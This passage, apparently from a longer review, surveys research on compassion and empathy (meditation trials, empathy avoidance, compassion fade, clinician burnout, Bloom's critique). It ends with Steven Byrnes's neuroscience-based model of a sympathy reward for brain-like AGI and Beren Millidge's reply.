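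Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil (2018) found in *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* that meditation seemed to raise compassion and empathy but had no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feeling connected to others. The gain in compassion was reliable only in trials where the control group was passive, such as a waiting list, and the meditation teacher was also an author of the study.

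A teacher who is also an author may teach better, but she may also convey what she hopes will happen, and she has a stake in how the researchers analyse the data. Condon's experiment fits both of Kreplin's conditions, since it used a waiting list and the teacher, Willa Miller, co-wrote the paper. Joan Halifax, who wrote the meditations for Ashar's trial, also co-wrote its paper, though participants heard her only in recordings. Kreplin's comparisons rest on small subsets of studies, and finding no reliable gain in a few trials doesn't show that the gain is zero. They also pooled all kinds of meditation, so they are weaker evidence about compassion training than about meditation in general.

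### How much of the effect on helping remains

| Study | Trained / control | Control group | Same practice time? | Same expectation? | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiberg and colleagues | 27 / 32 | Memory training | Yes | No | Rose by about 0.5 standard deviations more |
| Weng | 20 / 21 | Reappraisal | Yes | No | $1.14 against $0.62 |
| Condon and colleagues | 20 / 19 | Waiting list | No | No | 50% against 16% |
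| Lim and colleagues (mindfulness) | 27 / 29 | Cognitive-skills app | Roughly | No | 37% against 14% |
| Ashar and colleagues | 21 / 18 | Listening to stories | No | No | $8.17 more, reliable |
| Ashar and colleagues | 21 / 18 | Fake oxytocin | No | Yes | $5.95 more, not reliable |

None of these control groups matched both practice time and expectation. When the control group spent as long on its own training, the compassion group still helped more, by roughly half a standard deviation. But the results of Leiberg, Weng and Lim all fall just below the p = .05 cut-off. If the effect were that large and the studies were big enough to detect it, some of the p-values should have been well below .05. Results that all fall this close to the cut-off are more typical of a smaller effect, with the studies that failed to find it left unpublished.

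When the control group expected to become just as compassionate, the meditators' advantage in giving was about the same size, 0.48 standard deviations. But the data are also compatible with no advantage, and the meditators' low starting point probably inflated the estimate. A small effect on helping is more likely than none, mainly because of the ReSource results, which come from a much larger and longer study. It is still unknown how much of any effect comes from compassion practice and how much from expecting to become kinder.

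A better trial would be feasible. It would need at least 45 people per group, and the control group would spend 20 minutes a day on an exercise they believed would make them more compassionate but that included no compassion practice. The person running the test would not know which group each participant was in. The test should also let participants walk away, because the two-pathway model predicts that training will make the most difference to those who would otherwise have left. Of the tests in the table, only the waiting room comes close to offering that choice.

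## Avoiding empathy, and caring less as victims multiply

People can avoid another person's suffering before they feel anything about it. In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the sufferer, and participants had to watch or listen at least for a while. But a nurse who dreads changing the burned patient's dressing can swap shifts with a colleague, so she never hears him cry out and feels neither distress nor compassion.

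### Reasons to stay away

The psychologist Jamil Zaki (2014), in *Empathy: A Motivated Account*, argued that people often choose whether to empathise, though they may not notice themselves choosing. He uses "empathy" broadly, for sharing another person's feelings, working them out, or just noticing that the other person has feelings at all. He gives three reasons why people avoid it:

- Pain. Sharing someone's suffering feels bad.
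- Cost. People who feel for someone may end up giving time or money, or feeling guilty if they don't.
- Interference with competition. Feeling for an opponent makes it harder to beat him. Zaki's example is an American football player who shares the pain of the men he tackles.

People may also seek out empathy because they enjoy sharing happiness, want to be close to others, and like to look kind. To avoid it, they can stay away from situations that would evoke it, turn their attention elsewhere, or reinterpret what they see.

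Field studies show people avoiding exposure to suffering. Passers-by at a university kept further away from a charity table with a picture of a suffering child than from one with a picture of a healthy child. Mark Davis and colleagues found in 1999 that people who scored high on distress were less willing to do volunteer work that would bring them close to suffering, such as work with disfigured patients. This held for actual volunteers as well as for students who only imagined volunteering. The finding is evidence, though only correlational, that distress leads to withdrawal outside the laboratory.

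People also avoid being asked for help. Residents opened the door less often after a flyer warned them that a charity collector was coming. When a Swedish retail chain installed recycling machines that offered to donate the deposit on bottles, its customers recycled less. But these people may have been avoiding the request rather than a feeling.

In an experiment described by Zaki, Laura Shaw, Daniel Batson and Matthew Todd (1994) told some participants, but not others, that they would later have a chance to make a costly gift to a homeless person. Everyone then chose between hearing an emotional appeal from that person and a neutral one. Those who had been told about the gift were more likely to avoid the emotional appeal.

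In Batson's vocabulary "empathy" means concern, so these participants were avoiding the feeling that makes people help. The two-pathway model attributes withdrawal to distress, but these participants seem to have withdrawn because they expected compassion to make them give up a lot. The easy-escape experiments could not detect this, because they offered a way out only after participants had heard or seen the victim.

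People who can't leave can still change how they see the sufferer. In a 1966 experiment by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, participants who expected to keep watching someone receive shocks thought worse of that person than those who expected the shocks to end sooner. When people can't leave, their distress may therefore lead to contempt as well as to help. For example, a nurse who has to change a dressing every morning might decide that the patient is making a fuss.

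### Choosing between two decks

Daryl Cameron and colleagues (2019) measured avoidance with the empathy selection task, in which empathising takes effort but no money. A participant repeatedly chooses between two decks of cards, labelled "feel" and "describe", and after each choice sees a photograph of a stranger. If she picked "feel", she tries to share the person's feelings and writes down words for them. If she picked "describe", she writes down what the person looks like. Her score is how often she picks "feel".

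Across 11 experiments with about 1,200 people, participants picked "feel" about 35% of the time on average. They avoided it for happy faces as well as sad ones, so they weren't simply avoiding pain. They rated empathising as harder than describing, and people who found it harder tended to choose it less. In two of the experiments, Cameron's group told half the participants they were very good at empathising. Those participants chose "feel" more often and said it took less effort, which suggests that expected difficulty affects the choice. *Motivational effects on empathic choices* reports the same avoidance in seven more experiments with 1,348 people.

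How often people choose to empathise also depends on what else they can choose. In *To empathize with a group or an individual?*, Moche, Noryd and colleagues (2025) asked 296 people to make 20 choices about photographs of one person and 20 about photographs of groups.

| | One person | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to empathise | 34% of trials | 53% of trials |
| Effort of empathising (1 to 5) | 3.56 | 3.46 |
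| Effort of describing (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.30 |
| Distress when empathising (1 to 7) | 2.51 | 2.59 |
| Distress when describing (1 to 7) | 2.00 | 2.21 |

Empathising with a group took about as much effort as empathising with one person, but describing a group was much harder than describing one person. The gap in effort between the empathy and description decks was therefore smaller for groups (0.16) than for individuals (0.82), and people chose empathy more often for groups. They also felt more successful at empathising with groups, perhaps because the group photographs showed whole bodies and more varied expressions, while the individual photographs were headshots.

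Two later studies found that effort does not always predict choice. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), 24 healthy adults rated empathising as clearly more effortful than describing, but the correlation between their ratings and how often they chose to empathise was only −.09. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) also found no reliable correlation. Both samples were small, so the studies could have missed a modest relationship. The best evidence for the effort explanation is still the experiment that changed people's beliefs about their own ability.

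The task also has little to do with suffering. Moche and colleagues used mostly neutral faces and gave no hint that anyone needed help, and ratings of distress stayed near the bottom of the scale. A person who would rather write "brown hair, glasses" than guess a stranger's mood may still go to a friend who is crying. The 35% is best read as a preference between two short writing exercises, not as a measure of how often people turn away from someone in pain.

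### Avoiding compassion as well

Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht (2022) used a version of the same task to test whether people choose to feel compassion when they can, as they should if it is warm and pleasant. Participants mostly avoided it. They rated compassion as more mentally taxing than either empathy or staying detached, and those who found it more taxing chose it less often. They avoided it less, and found it less taxing, for people close to them.

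These findings contradict the popular claim that compassion is the easy alternative to empathy. They also count against Singer's view if it implies that untrained people find compassion rewarding as soon as they try it. Participants may have thought they had to work out what a stranger felt before they could care about it, which would make compassion the longer task.

The findings don't show that compassion wears people out, because an activity can take effort without doing lasting harm. Many people avoid running and say it is tiring, but regular runners are not usually more exhausted than everyone else. Singer's claim is about carers over months or years, and about people who have practised compassion. Scheffer's participants were untrained and only briefly encountered the people they were asked to care about. A nurse who has looked after a patient for three weeks may find compassion for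 him much easier, as Scheffer's participants did with people they knew.

Compassion seems to take effort at first, especially toward strangers, and practice or closeness may reduce the effort. The selection tasks can't show whether compassion then protects people from exhaustion.

### One child, two children, eight children

People may also feel less concern or give less as the number of victims rises, an effect called compassion fade. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) found in *Compassion Fade* that it can begin with the second victim.

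In one experiment, 168 Swedish students earned 70 kronor for filling in a survey and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about one hungry child, either a girl called Rokia or a boy called Moussa, gave 24.5 kronor on average, while those who read about both gave 21.5. The difference was significant only on a one-sided test.

In the next experiment, 107 students decided how much to give to one, two and eight children, and their gifts averaged 24.9, 23.4 and 21.3 kronor. The total fell by only about 14% between one child and eight, while the amount per child fell from 24.9 kronor to 2.7, though the students had only 70 kronor to give. Most of the fall per child came from students giving roughly the same total however many children needed it. The result counts as compassion fade because the total also fell.

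Electrodes on the students' faces recorded the muscle that draws the cheek back in a smile. Its activity was highest for a single child and dropped sharply for two. Activity in the frowning muscle did not change reliably. Students whose smiling muscle was more active also gave more, most clearly when there was only one child. Västfjäll and colleagues conclude that positive feeling fades as the number of children rises. But a smile at a photograph may reflect pleasure at the thought of giving, and their questionnaires measured how people felt about donating. The researchers didn't separate tenderness toward the child from the donor's satisfaction with herself.

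A related finding is the identifiable-victim effect, in which people give more to a victim with a name and a face than to unnamed or statistical victims. It is easy to confuse with caring less as victims multiply, because charity appeals usually name a lone victim but not the members of a large group. In Västfjäll's donation studies every child had a name and a photograph, so only the number of children varied.

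In a different experiment by the same group, students chose between two plans for dealing with a chemical leak. The first would kill either 40 or 60 people and the second either 150 people or nobody, with equal chances in each case. About half chose the second plan, although its expected death toll was higher (75 against 50). When its better outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one named engineer, only 34% chose it. The name may have made that death feel real, but the change also removed the chance that nobody would die, which many students had said attracted them. A version in which one unnamed person died would have separated these two explanations.

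### Three explanations for the fall

Attention is the simplest explanation for why people care less as victims multiply. People form a clearer impression of one person than of several, and a clearer impression may produce a stronger feeling. Stephan Dickert and Paul Slovic found that people felt more sympathy for a child when they could see the child than when they judged from memory, and less sympathy when other children were also in view.

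If so, presenting several children as a single unit should restore the feeling. Västfjäll's group showed some students one photograph of the children together and told them the children were a family. Other students saw the same children in separate photographs, with no mention of a family.

| Children | Hypothetical gift (kronor) | Positive feeling (0 to 5) | Negative feeling (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
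| One | 31.8 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Two, unrelated | 25.9 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Eight, unrelated | 20.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Two, one family | 32.9 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Eight, one family | 32.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Describing the eight children as a family brought gifts back to the level for a single child. That supports the attention explanation, but people also thought the family needed more help than the eight unrelated children, so greater need could explain part of the increase. The family also produced the most negative feeling and one of the highest average gifts, so feeling worse did not make people give less. Each group had only about 26 people.

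A second explanation is that people give less when their help seems small relative to the problem. They value saving the same number of lives less when the disaster is larger. In Västfjäll's experiment with hypothetical gifts, students thought a gift was slightly less likely to make a real difference to two children than to one (4.1 against 4.4 out of 5). This belief didn't account for the smaller gifts, but how good the students felt about donating did.

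Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov (2005) provide a better test, because they set the same total price for treating one sick child and for treating a group of eight. A donation covered the same share of the price either way, but would help save more lives if it went to the group. People still gave far more for the single child. A sense of futility can't easily explain that, though it may matter when a need has no obvious limit, as in a famine. People also felt more distress about the single child than about the group, so greater distress went with more giving in this experiment.

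Cameron and Payne (2011) offered a third explanation, that people hold their feelings down because they expect a large group's needs to overwhelm them. In their first experiment, 120 people saw either one child or eight children from Darfur, and only some expected to be asked for money. Those who expected the request felt less compassion for eight children than for one, while those who did not felt more. In the second experiment, compassion fell as the number of victims rose only in people skilled at regulating their emotions. In the third, it fell when the researchers told people to hold their emotions down, but not when they told them to let themselves feel.

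Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment online with 1,177 people. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request. Their mood also fell more after seeing eight. The number of children did not reliably affect how much they said they would donate.

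The replication also showed that the original design did not reliably control whether people expected a donation request. More than half of the people who had heard nothing about donating expected a request anyway, probably because photographs of starving children look like charity advertisements, and a third of those who had been warned said they didn't expect one. When Hagman and colleagues sorted people by what they actually expected, the predicted pattern still did not appear.

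The replication doesn't support the attention explanation either, though Slovic and Västfjäll, who favour it, are among the co-authors. If people can't feel much for a crowd, compassion should have fallen in every condition, but it rose in all of them. Because the replication produced no fade in compassion, it can't show what causes one. Cameron and Payne's other two experiments are still evidence that people hold back compassion, though they came from the same laboratory and the replication didn't repeat them.

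### How much of the effect is real

Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley (2016) pooled 41 studies of the identifiable-victim effect and found an average correlation of .05, so whether a victim is identifiable accounts for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in helping. The effect was stronger when a photograph showed a single poor child, the kind of appeal charities favour.

Marcus Butts and colleagues (2019) pooled research on compassion fade with about 13,000 participants. They found that as the number of victims rose, people intended to help less and did help less. They linked this decrease to how good people expected to feel about helping and how much difference they thought they would make. The pooled research therefore supports the drop-in-the-ocean explanation better than Västfjäll's experiment did.

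Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman (2023) reanalysed the studies Lee and Feeley had pooled, using methods that allow for missing null results, and found signs of publication bias. They then repeated a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic, in which people gave an average of $2.38 out of $5 to help Rokia, but $1.14 when the appeal described the crisis in statistics. The replication, with about 1,000 people, found no identifiable-victim effect, and its data rule out anything more than a tiny one under the conditions it used.

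Maier's participants said what they would give, while those in the original 2007 study gave real money. People may be generous to everyone when it costs them nothing. This doesn't fully explain the failure to replicate, since several studies that did find such effects, including two of Västfjäll's, also used hypothetical gifts.

Eight children need about eight times as much help as one. Even if the fade turns out to be close to zero, nothing in this research suggests that people's feelings or gifts rise by anything like that much. In Hagman's experiment, compassion did rise with the number of children, but the number accounted for only about 2% of the variation in compassion. The safest conclusion is that people's concern hardly responds to how many people need help. It is much less certain that concern falls as the number grows.

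### Burnout, distress and concern

Avoidance looks different in a job like nursing, where people can't choose the "describe" deck. In the psychologist Christina Maslach's standard account, burnout has three parts: emotional exhaustion, depersonalisation (treating people in a detached or callous way), and a reduced sense of achievement.

Some clinicians may protect themselves by responding less to pain. Zaki cites studies in which doctors and nurses consistently rated patients' pain lower than the patients did. In another study, physicians' brains responded less than usual about a tenth of a second after they saw someone pricked with a needle. A weaker response makes it easier to cut into a patient, but it could also lead a nurse to give too little morphine. It may reflect habit more than choice, since a tenth of a second leaves little time for a decision.

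Distress and concern are associated with burnout in different ways. Ezequiel Gleichgerrcht and Jean Decety (2013) surveyed 7,584 practising physicians and found that those with more concern tended to get more satisfaction from caring for others. Burnout and secondary traumatic stress (symptoms like those of trauma in people who work with its victims) were more closely related to distress and to difficulty identifying one's own feelings. Singer's account predicts this pattern. Similarly, in eight of the ten studies reviewed by Helen Wilkinson and colleagues (2017), health workers with more empathy reported less burnout.

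Correlations like these can't show that concern protects people from burnout, because burnout may make people care less. The measures also overlap. A doctor who admits that she has become callous toward patients scores higher on burnout and is likely to score lower on concern, so part of the correlation is built into the questionnaires.

Following the same people over time helps show what causes what. *Emotion regulation and compassion fatigue in mental health professionals* (2025) compared three ways in which therapists and other professionals handled their emotions. Those who hid their feelings or felt overwhelmed by them had more compassion fatigue at any given time, but only feeling overwhelmed was associated with a later increase. This fits Eisenberg's view that harm comes from feelings people cannot manage, though a stressful year could leave people both overwhelmed and exhausted.

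The disagreement over the name "compassion fatigue" comes from this evidence. Writers on nursing began using the term in the early 1990s, and the psychologist Charles Figley popularised it for the strain of caring for traumatised people. The survey of physicians supports Singer's preferred name, "empathic distress fatigue", since burnout was more closely related to distress than to concern. Scheffer's results are a reason for caution, because people who find compassion demanding might tire of it if they had to feel it for 12 hours a day.

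Researchers use the term "compassion fatigue" loosely. Some use it for scores on secondary traumatic stress, as the Korean hospice study showed. Västfjäll and colleagues use it for the fading of sympathy as victims multiply, which can happen in someone who has never cared for a patient. Singer's term, "empathic distress fatigue", describes the feeling more precisely but still attributes the exhaustion to the carer's feelings. A nurse with twice as many patients as she can manage may be exhausted whatever she feels about them, and neither term would give a hospital a reason to hire more nurses.

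### Bloom's case against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom made the best-known argument for choosing compassion over empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what you think another person feels, and he does not object to understanding other people's minds. He objects mainly that empathy works like a spotlight, focusing on one person and leaving out others. It favours people who are close, attractive or similar to us, it is insensitive to the number of people suffering, and it exhausts those who feel it strongly. He recommends "rational compassion", which means caring about others without sharing their pain and using reason to decide how to help them. He draws on Singer's work with Ricard to argue that people can sustain this kind of concern.

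Scientific American's *The Good and Bad of Empathy* describes research by Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe, who asked Americans about Arabs, Hungarians about Muslim refugees, and Greeks about Germans. People who felt much more empathy for their own group than for the other group were less willing to help the other group. Their general level of concern did not predict whether they would help. Bruneau concluded that programmes that bring enemies together should try to narrow this gap in empathy, because raising everyone's empathy might only increase what they feel for their own side.

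Bloom's critics argue that the bias in empathy comes from people's choices. According to *Empathy at the Gates* (2022), empathy may be partial because people have more reason to make the effort for relatives than for strangers. If so, changing those reasons could change the bias, and it would be premature to give up on empathy. Karina Schumann, Zaki and Carol Dweck (2014) found some support for this when they let White participants fast-forward through a recording of another student describing a painful experience. Participants spent less time listening when the student was Black, but only if they believed a person's capacity for empathy is fixed.

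Bloom could answer that people will go on favoring their friends and relatives, whatever the reason. A laboratory recording also isn't enough to show that changing people's beliefs about empathy changes whom they help over the years. But if people can direct empathy, its narrowness isn't fixed like the width of a spotlight's beam, which weakens one of Bloom's claims.

A bigger difficulty for Bloom is that compassion has many of the same faults as empathy. Scheffer's participants avoided compassion, especially for strangers. The studies of compassion fade asked about sympathy and compassion, and found that concern hardly changed with the number of victims. Bloom himself cites a 1995 experiment by Batson and colleagues about Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a terminal illness. Participants could move her up a waiting list for treatment, ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer.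 Of those told to stay objective, 33% moved her up, compared with 73% of those told to imagine how she felt. Batson's other studies show that this instruction produces mainly concern, so the result is evidence that compassion can be unfair.

Bloom can accept this, because he wants reason to govern compassion. But if reasoning corrects the bias in compassion, it might correct the bias in empathy too. The remaining argument for compassion is that it is less painful and may be easier to sustain, which rests on Singer's training studies and the correlations with burnout. Bloom has better support on justice. Scientific American reports that in Decety and Keith Yoder's 2016 study of 265 people, understanding other people's perspectives predicted how much participants cared about injustice to others, but sharing their feelings did not.

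## How a brain-like agent could be rewarded for sympathy

Bloom holds that people can have rational compassion without sharing anyone's pain. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks compassion and shared pain are more closely related. He argues that other people's welfare matters to us largely because of a built-in reward that also makes their suffering unpleasant to think about. He wants to understand this reward because someone may one day build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) that learns the way a brain does, and its designers would have to decide what to reward it for.

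### A learning system and a steering system

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning system, which includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts with random connections and builds a model of the world from experience. Genes specify the circuits of the steering system, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. These circuits send the reward signals that shape what a person comes to want. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the learning system to an untrained artificial neural network, which could learn almost anything.

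Hunger shows how the steering system works. According to Byrnes, one group of cells in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food rewarding, and reducing fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain.

Reward in this model is a positive or negative signal inside the brain. A desire is a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Desires last only while rewards keep following them. If the nurse's brain stopped producing reward in response to her patients' relief, she would gradually stop wanting them to feel relief.

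### Connecting a reward to "he is in pain"

Genes can build a sensor for low blood sugar, but not one for another person's pain. The nurse's idea that her patient is in pain is a pattern of activity in neurons whose connections formed during her lifetime, so her genes could not specify that pattern in advance. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. Learning alone can't solve it, because learning needs some signal to mark its errors.

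Byrnes proposed a solution in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, first published in 2022 and revised in 2025. Suppose a woman sees a man take a punch in the stomach. Part of her brain predicts from her current thoughts whether she should cringe, and it learned to do this from blows to her own stomach. The thought of his stomach being hit activates some of the same neurons as the thought of hers being hit, so the predictor produces a cringe signal, though a weaker one than a blow to her own would. Byrnes calls this signal a transient empathetic simulation. It takes a fraction of a second and is involuntary, like recognising a chair when she looks at it.

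A genetically specified circuit can't respond to the idea of a particular person, but it can respond to a cringe signal that arrives while a woman is thinking about a man. If she hates him, the same signal may trigger pleasure at his pain.

Byrnes distinguishes this simulation from ordinary empathy, which lasts longer and often takes effort. He suggests that in ordinary empathy, the prediction becomes strong enough that the woman's feelings match the man's. She then feels bad too, and wants either to help him or to shut him out.

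The steering system also needs some way to separate a signal about him from a signal about her. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) proposes four components:

1. Built-in detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They turn on a flag in the steering system that marks her as thinking about another human.
2. Predictors, mostly in and around the amygdala, learn which thoughts go with the detectors' responses. The flag can then turn on when she thinks about a person who isn't there.
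3. Involuntary attention turns her thoughts to whatever set off a detector. The predictors learn mainly at such moments, so they don't link the reaction to an unrelated daydream.
4. The flag briefly cuts off her attention to her own bodily sensations. The steering system can then treat a feeling signal that arrives during this gap as information about the other person.

This proposal concerns self-other distinction, but it places the sorting far from the supramarginal gyrus that Silani's group studied. Byrnes guesses that the flag is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, which mice need in order to care for pups.

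### Sympathy Reward

Byrnes thinks a single circuit uses these signals to produce both compassion and spite. Its effect depends on whether a person sees the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) divides the results into four kinds of reward.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about her |
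|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: she wants the friend to be happy and not to suffer | Approval Reward: she wants the friend to like and admire her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants the enemy to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward gives a person pleasure when someone she likes or admires seems happy, and displeasure when that person seems to suffer. Both feelings are stronger when the other person seems important to her, which Byrnes links to how physically aroused she becomes when she sees them.

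Byrnes considered calling Sympathy Reward "Empathy Reward" or "Compassion Reward" but decided that the choice hardly mattered, because none of these words has a settled technical meaning. Whether the reward resembles compassion or empathic distress does matter a good deal to psychologists who separate the two.

### Why believing that a friend suffers is enough

The mere belief that a friend is suffering can trigger Sympathy Reward, even if the friend is far away. Byrnes explains this with the example of a spider. Genes can build a detector for a big spider in a person's field of view, but not for an unseen spider that she has good reason to think is nearby, though both are dangerous. If only the detector caused punishment, she would feel better as soon as she closed her eyes, and she would learn that unseen spiders are nothing to worry about.

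In Byrnes's model, a predictor that has learned to associate thoughts of spiders with alarm can trigger that alarm. The thought of an unseen spider therefore brings a real punishment, and the person keeps avoiding unseen spiders. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal, because the brain extends its reaction to the new case before it sends the reward. If the brain extended the reaction only afterwards, the person would at first expect the unseen spider to be bad, then receive no punishment and drop the expectation.

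In the same way, the nurse can feel bad at home because she believes her patient is in pain, though hearing his cries would probably affect her more. In a discussion of the 2024 essay on the online forum LessWrong, Byrnes says that seeing a spider generally causes a stronger reaction than expecting one.

However, the nurse's belief about the patient triggers the circuit only while she is thinking about it. Sympathy Reward therefore depends on perceived suffering, which is the suffering an agent is attending to at the moment, rather than estimated suffering, which is all the suffering it believes exists. The nurse can't end the punishment just by leaving the room, but she might end it by going home and becoming absorbed in a film.

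### Five ways for sympathy to fail

Byrnes lists five ways in which Sympathy Reward can fail to respond to someone's suffering:

1. The person isn't thinking about the sufferer.
2. She is thinking about the sufferer, but not as a person. She may be looking at a deformity and not at the face.
3. She sees the sufferer as an enemy, so the suffering seems good.
4. She sees the sufferer as unimportant, which weakens the reward without turning it off.
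5. She has the impression that the sufferer is doing well.

These failures can be accidental, but Byrnes argues that Sympathy Reward also gives people a motive to bring them about. When the nurse thinks about her patient's pain, she receives punishment, which stops if she relieves the pain or if any of the five failures occurs. She can therefore learn to want the patient comfortable and also to want him out of her thoughts. The simplest way to do the latter is to look away and think about something else. She may do this without deciding to, because people tend to drift towards thoughts that feel better.

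The other four failures would give her the same relief. She might think of the arm as a wound to clean, decide that the patient is rude, tell herself that he is one case among hundreds, or conclude that he is exaggerating. Lerner and Simmons's participants did something similar when they thought less of a victim they expected to keep watching.

### Why people pay attention anyway

Byrnes gives three partial answers to the question that puzzles him, which is why people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He finds it easy to explain why they sometimes ignore the friend.

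Approval Reward makes it pleasant to imagine being a compassionate person, because other people would admire that. Byrnes also uses it to explain why helpers often feel better than they did before they learned of the problem. When a nurse relieves a patient's pain, she ends the punishment that the patient's suffering caused her, which only brings her back to how she felt before. He thinks any further pleasure comes from imagining how others would see her.

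The evidence from Batson's group fits this only partly. Concerned participants felt happier when the victim was safe, even if somebody else had saved her from the shocks. Sympathy Reward predicts that, but if approval added to the pleasure, we would expect people who had helped to feel better than those who hadn't. Fultz and colleagues also found that concerned women helped more when they believed nobody would know. Byrnes explains cases like this by saying that people can consciously believe they won't be found out and still react a little as if they might be. He also thinks people can care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. Both ideas are plausible, but they make it hard to say what result would count against Approval Reward.

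His second answer is that attention can be involuntary. Anxiety can keep a person thinking about something she would rather not think about, as when a parent can't stop thinking about a sick child. The third is that people have other social drives, including love and a general drive to think about and interact with others.

Approval Reward would do little to keep people from avoiding a sufferer in advance. The blogger Jai coined the name Copenhagen Interpretation of Ethics for the tendency to blame people who get involved in a problem without solving it more than people who never go near it. Byrnes explains this tendency as an indirect consequence of Sympathy Reward. People learn that someone who feels strong sympathy for them makes a good friend, so they look for signs of sympathy in how others behave. Observers can judge a nurse's sympathy when they see her with a patient, but learn almost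 nothing about it from her absence. Her colleagues may think badly of her if she walks out while he cries, but may not notice if she swaps shifts to avoid him. Approval could even give her a reason to swap, since she would no longer risk being blamed for walking out. The same reasoning could apply to the residents who didn't open their doors to a charity collector.

### How the model compares with the psychology

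Byrnes doesn't divide social feelings as the psychologists do, so matching his model to their terms takes some interpretation. The punishment half of Sympathy Reward looks most like empathic distress. It is unpleasant, another person's suffering causes it, and a person can end it by escaping. It may not involve sharing the sufferer's feeling, since the circuit produces its own response to a brief simulation, but Eisenberg's anxious onlooker doesn't share it either. The positive half resembles the shared joy that Smith, Keating and Stotland thought motivated helping.

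Compassion in Singer's sense has no direct counterpart in Byrnes's model. She reports that trained people can feel warmth towards someone who is still suffering, whereas Sympathy Reward stays negative as long as the observer is thinking about the suffering. In the model, the warmth would have to come from something else, such as pride in being kind or love for the sufferer.

Singer's revised model treats care as a separate response to suffering and gives it a much larger part than Byrnes does. Byrnes thinks love has its own circuit in the hypothalamus, but he mentions it only briefly among the reasons people attend to a suffering friend. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he sees no need to give an AGI a separate love drive, because he doubts that engineering one would differ in any interesting way from engineering Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

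In mice, a pathway from the preoptic area to the dopamine system seems to make caring for a pup or a stressed adult rewarding. An agent with a similar drive would have a reason to approach a sufferer even if no one admired it for doing so. It would also have less incentive to look away, since it would lose the reward of caring if it left. But mice that care for others may also be relieving their own stress, so the two kinds of reward are hard to separate even in mice.

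In this model, the nurse may have learned through reward to want her patient comfortable, but once she has learned it, she wants it as an end in itself. By Batson's definition, that motive is altruistic, even though a punishment signal in her own brain produced it. She could also have an equally genuine wish not to think about him, and which wish she acted on would vary from day to day.

### Whether empathy needs its own mechanism

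Byrnes assumes that evolution built a special circuit for social reward. Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the basic form of empathy needs no such circuit. He calls the essay "pretty speculative".

A brain can't experience the reward for every possible situation, so Millidge thinks it learns a reward model, which predicts how good or bad a situation will be from its resemblance to earlier ones. The brain's model of the world also represents similar things in similar ways. "I burn my hand" and "he burns his hand" share the ideas of burning, hands and pain. Separate concepts for oneself and others would take about twice the storage and experience. The reward model is therefore likely to treat another person's burn as somewhat bad, even if the brain's built-in rewards are purely selfish. Millidge predicts that people will feel more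 empathy for those who resemble them, and that some form of empathy will be widespread among mammals.

Byrnes replied in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) that the brain would quickly correct this mistake. Tofu and feta look alike, but once a woman has tasted both, how much she likes one doesn't affect how much she likes the other. She can also easily tell eating tofu herself from a friend eating it, because she tastes it and feels full only when she eats it herself. If her brain can distinguish the two situations well enough to predict their consequences, it can learn to value them differently.

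Suppose a girl's brain has learned to predict a reward of −10 when she burns her hand. The first time she sees her brother burn his, the concepts shared between the two cases lead it to predict −6. But her own hand is fine, so if her built-in rewards are all selfish, she receives 0. If each experience halves the error, the prediction goes from −6 to −3 to −1.5, and after ten experiences it is about −0.006. She would feel something for her brother at first, but soon almost nothing.

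Byrnes accepts that this early spillover could happen in babies and that the overlap between the concepts lasts. His own model depends on that overlap but, unlike Millidge's, has a mechanism that preserves the effect. When the flag indicates that the girl is thinking about someone else, the steering system can withhold the correction, so the overlap keeps producing a signal. The circuit then produces a real punishment, so her learning system isn't trained to unlearn the response.

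A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay suggests another way spillover could last. Young social animals depend on others, so other animals' welfare often does predict their own, and the reward model would be correct to assign it value. Byrnes answers that people drop many childhood habits when their circumstances change, and that teenagers often care little about their parents' happiness while still depending on them. His answer is strongest for adults who could neglect others without harming themselves. In a small group whose members need one another all their lives, others' welfare would continue to predict one's own.

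Millidge points to rats that give up food when the lever that delivers it also shocks another rat, and to signs of empathy in many other species. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a mechanism that evolved for parental care could be just as widespread. He also cites a brain-recording study of Jewish Israeli and Palestinian adolescents. Both groups at first responded to the pain of either side, then suppressed their response to the other side's pain. That fits empathy by default, but it also fits a quick simulation followed by a judgement about who is an enemy.

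An artificial agent would allow a more direct test. Researchers could reward it only for its own condition, let it learn a reward model among other agents, and keep training it for a long time. If Byrnes is right, any value it placed on the others' welfare should appear early and then fade, unless their welfare affected its own. If Millidge is right, some of that value should last, particularly for agents like itself. Millidge acknowledges that larger reward models might draw finer distinctions, which would bring his prediction closer to Byrnes's.

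### Giving the reward to an agent

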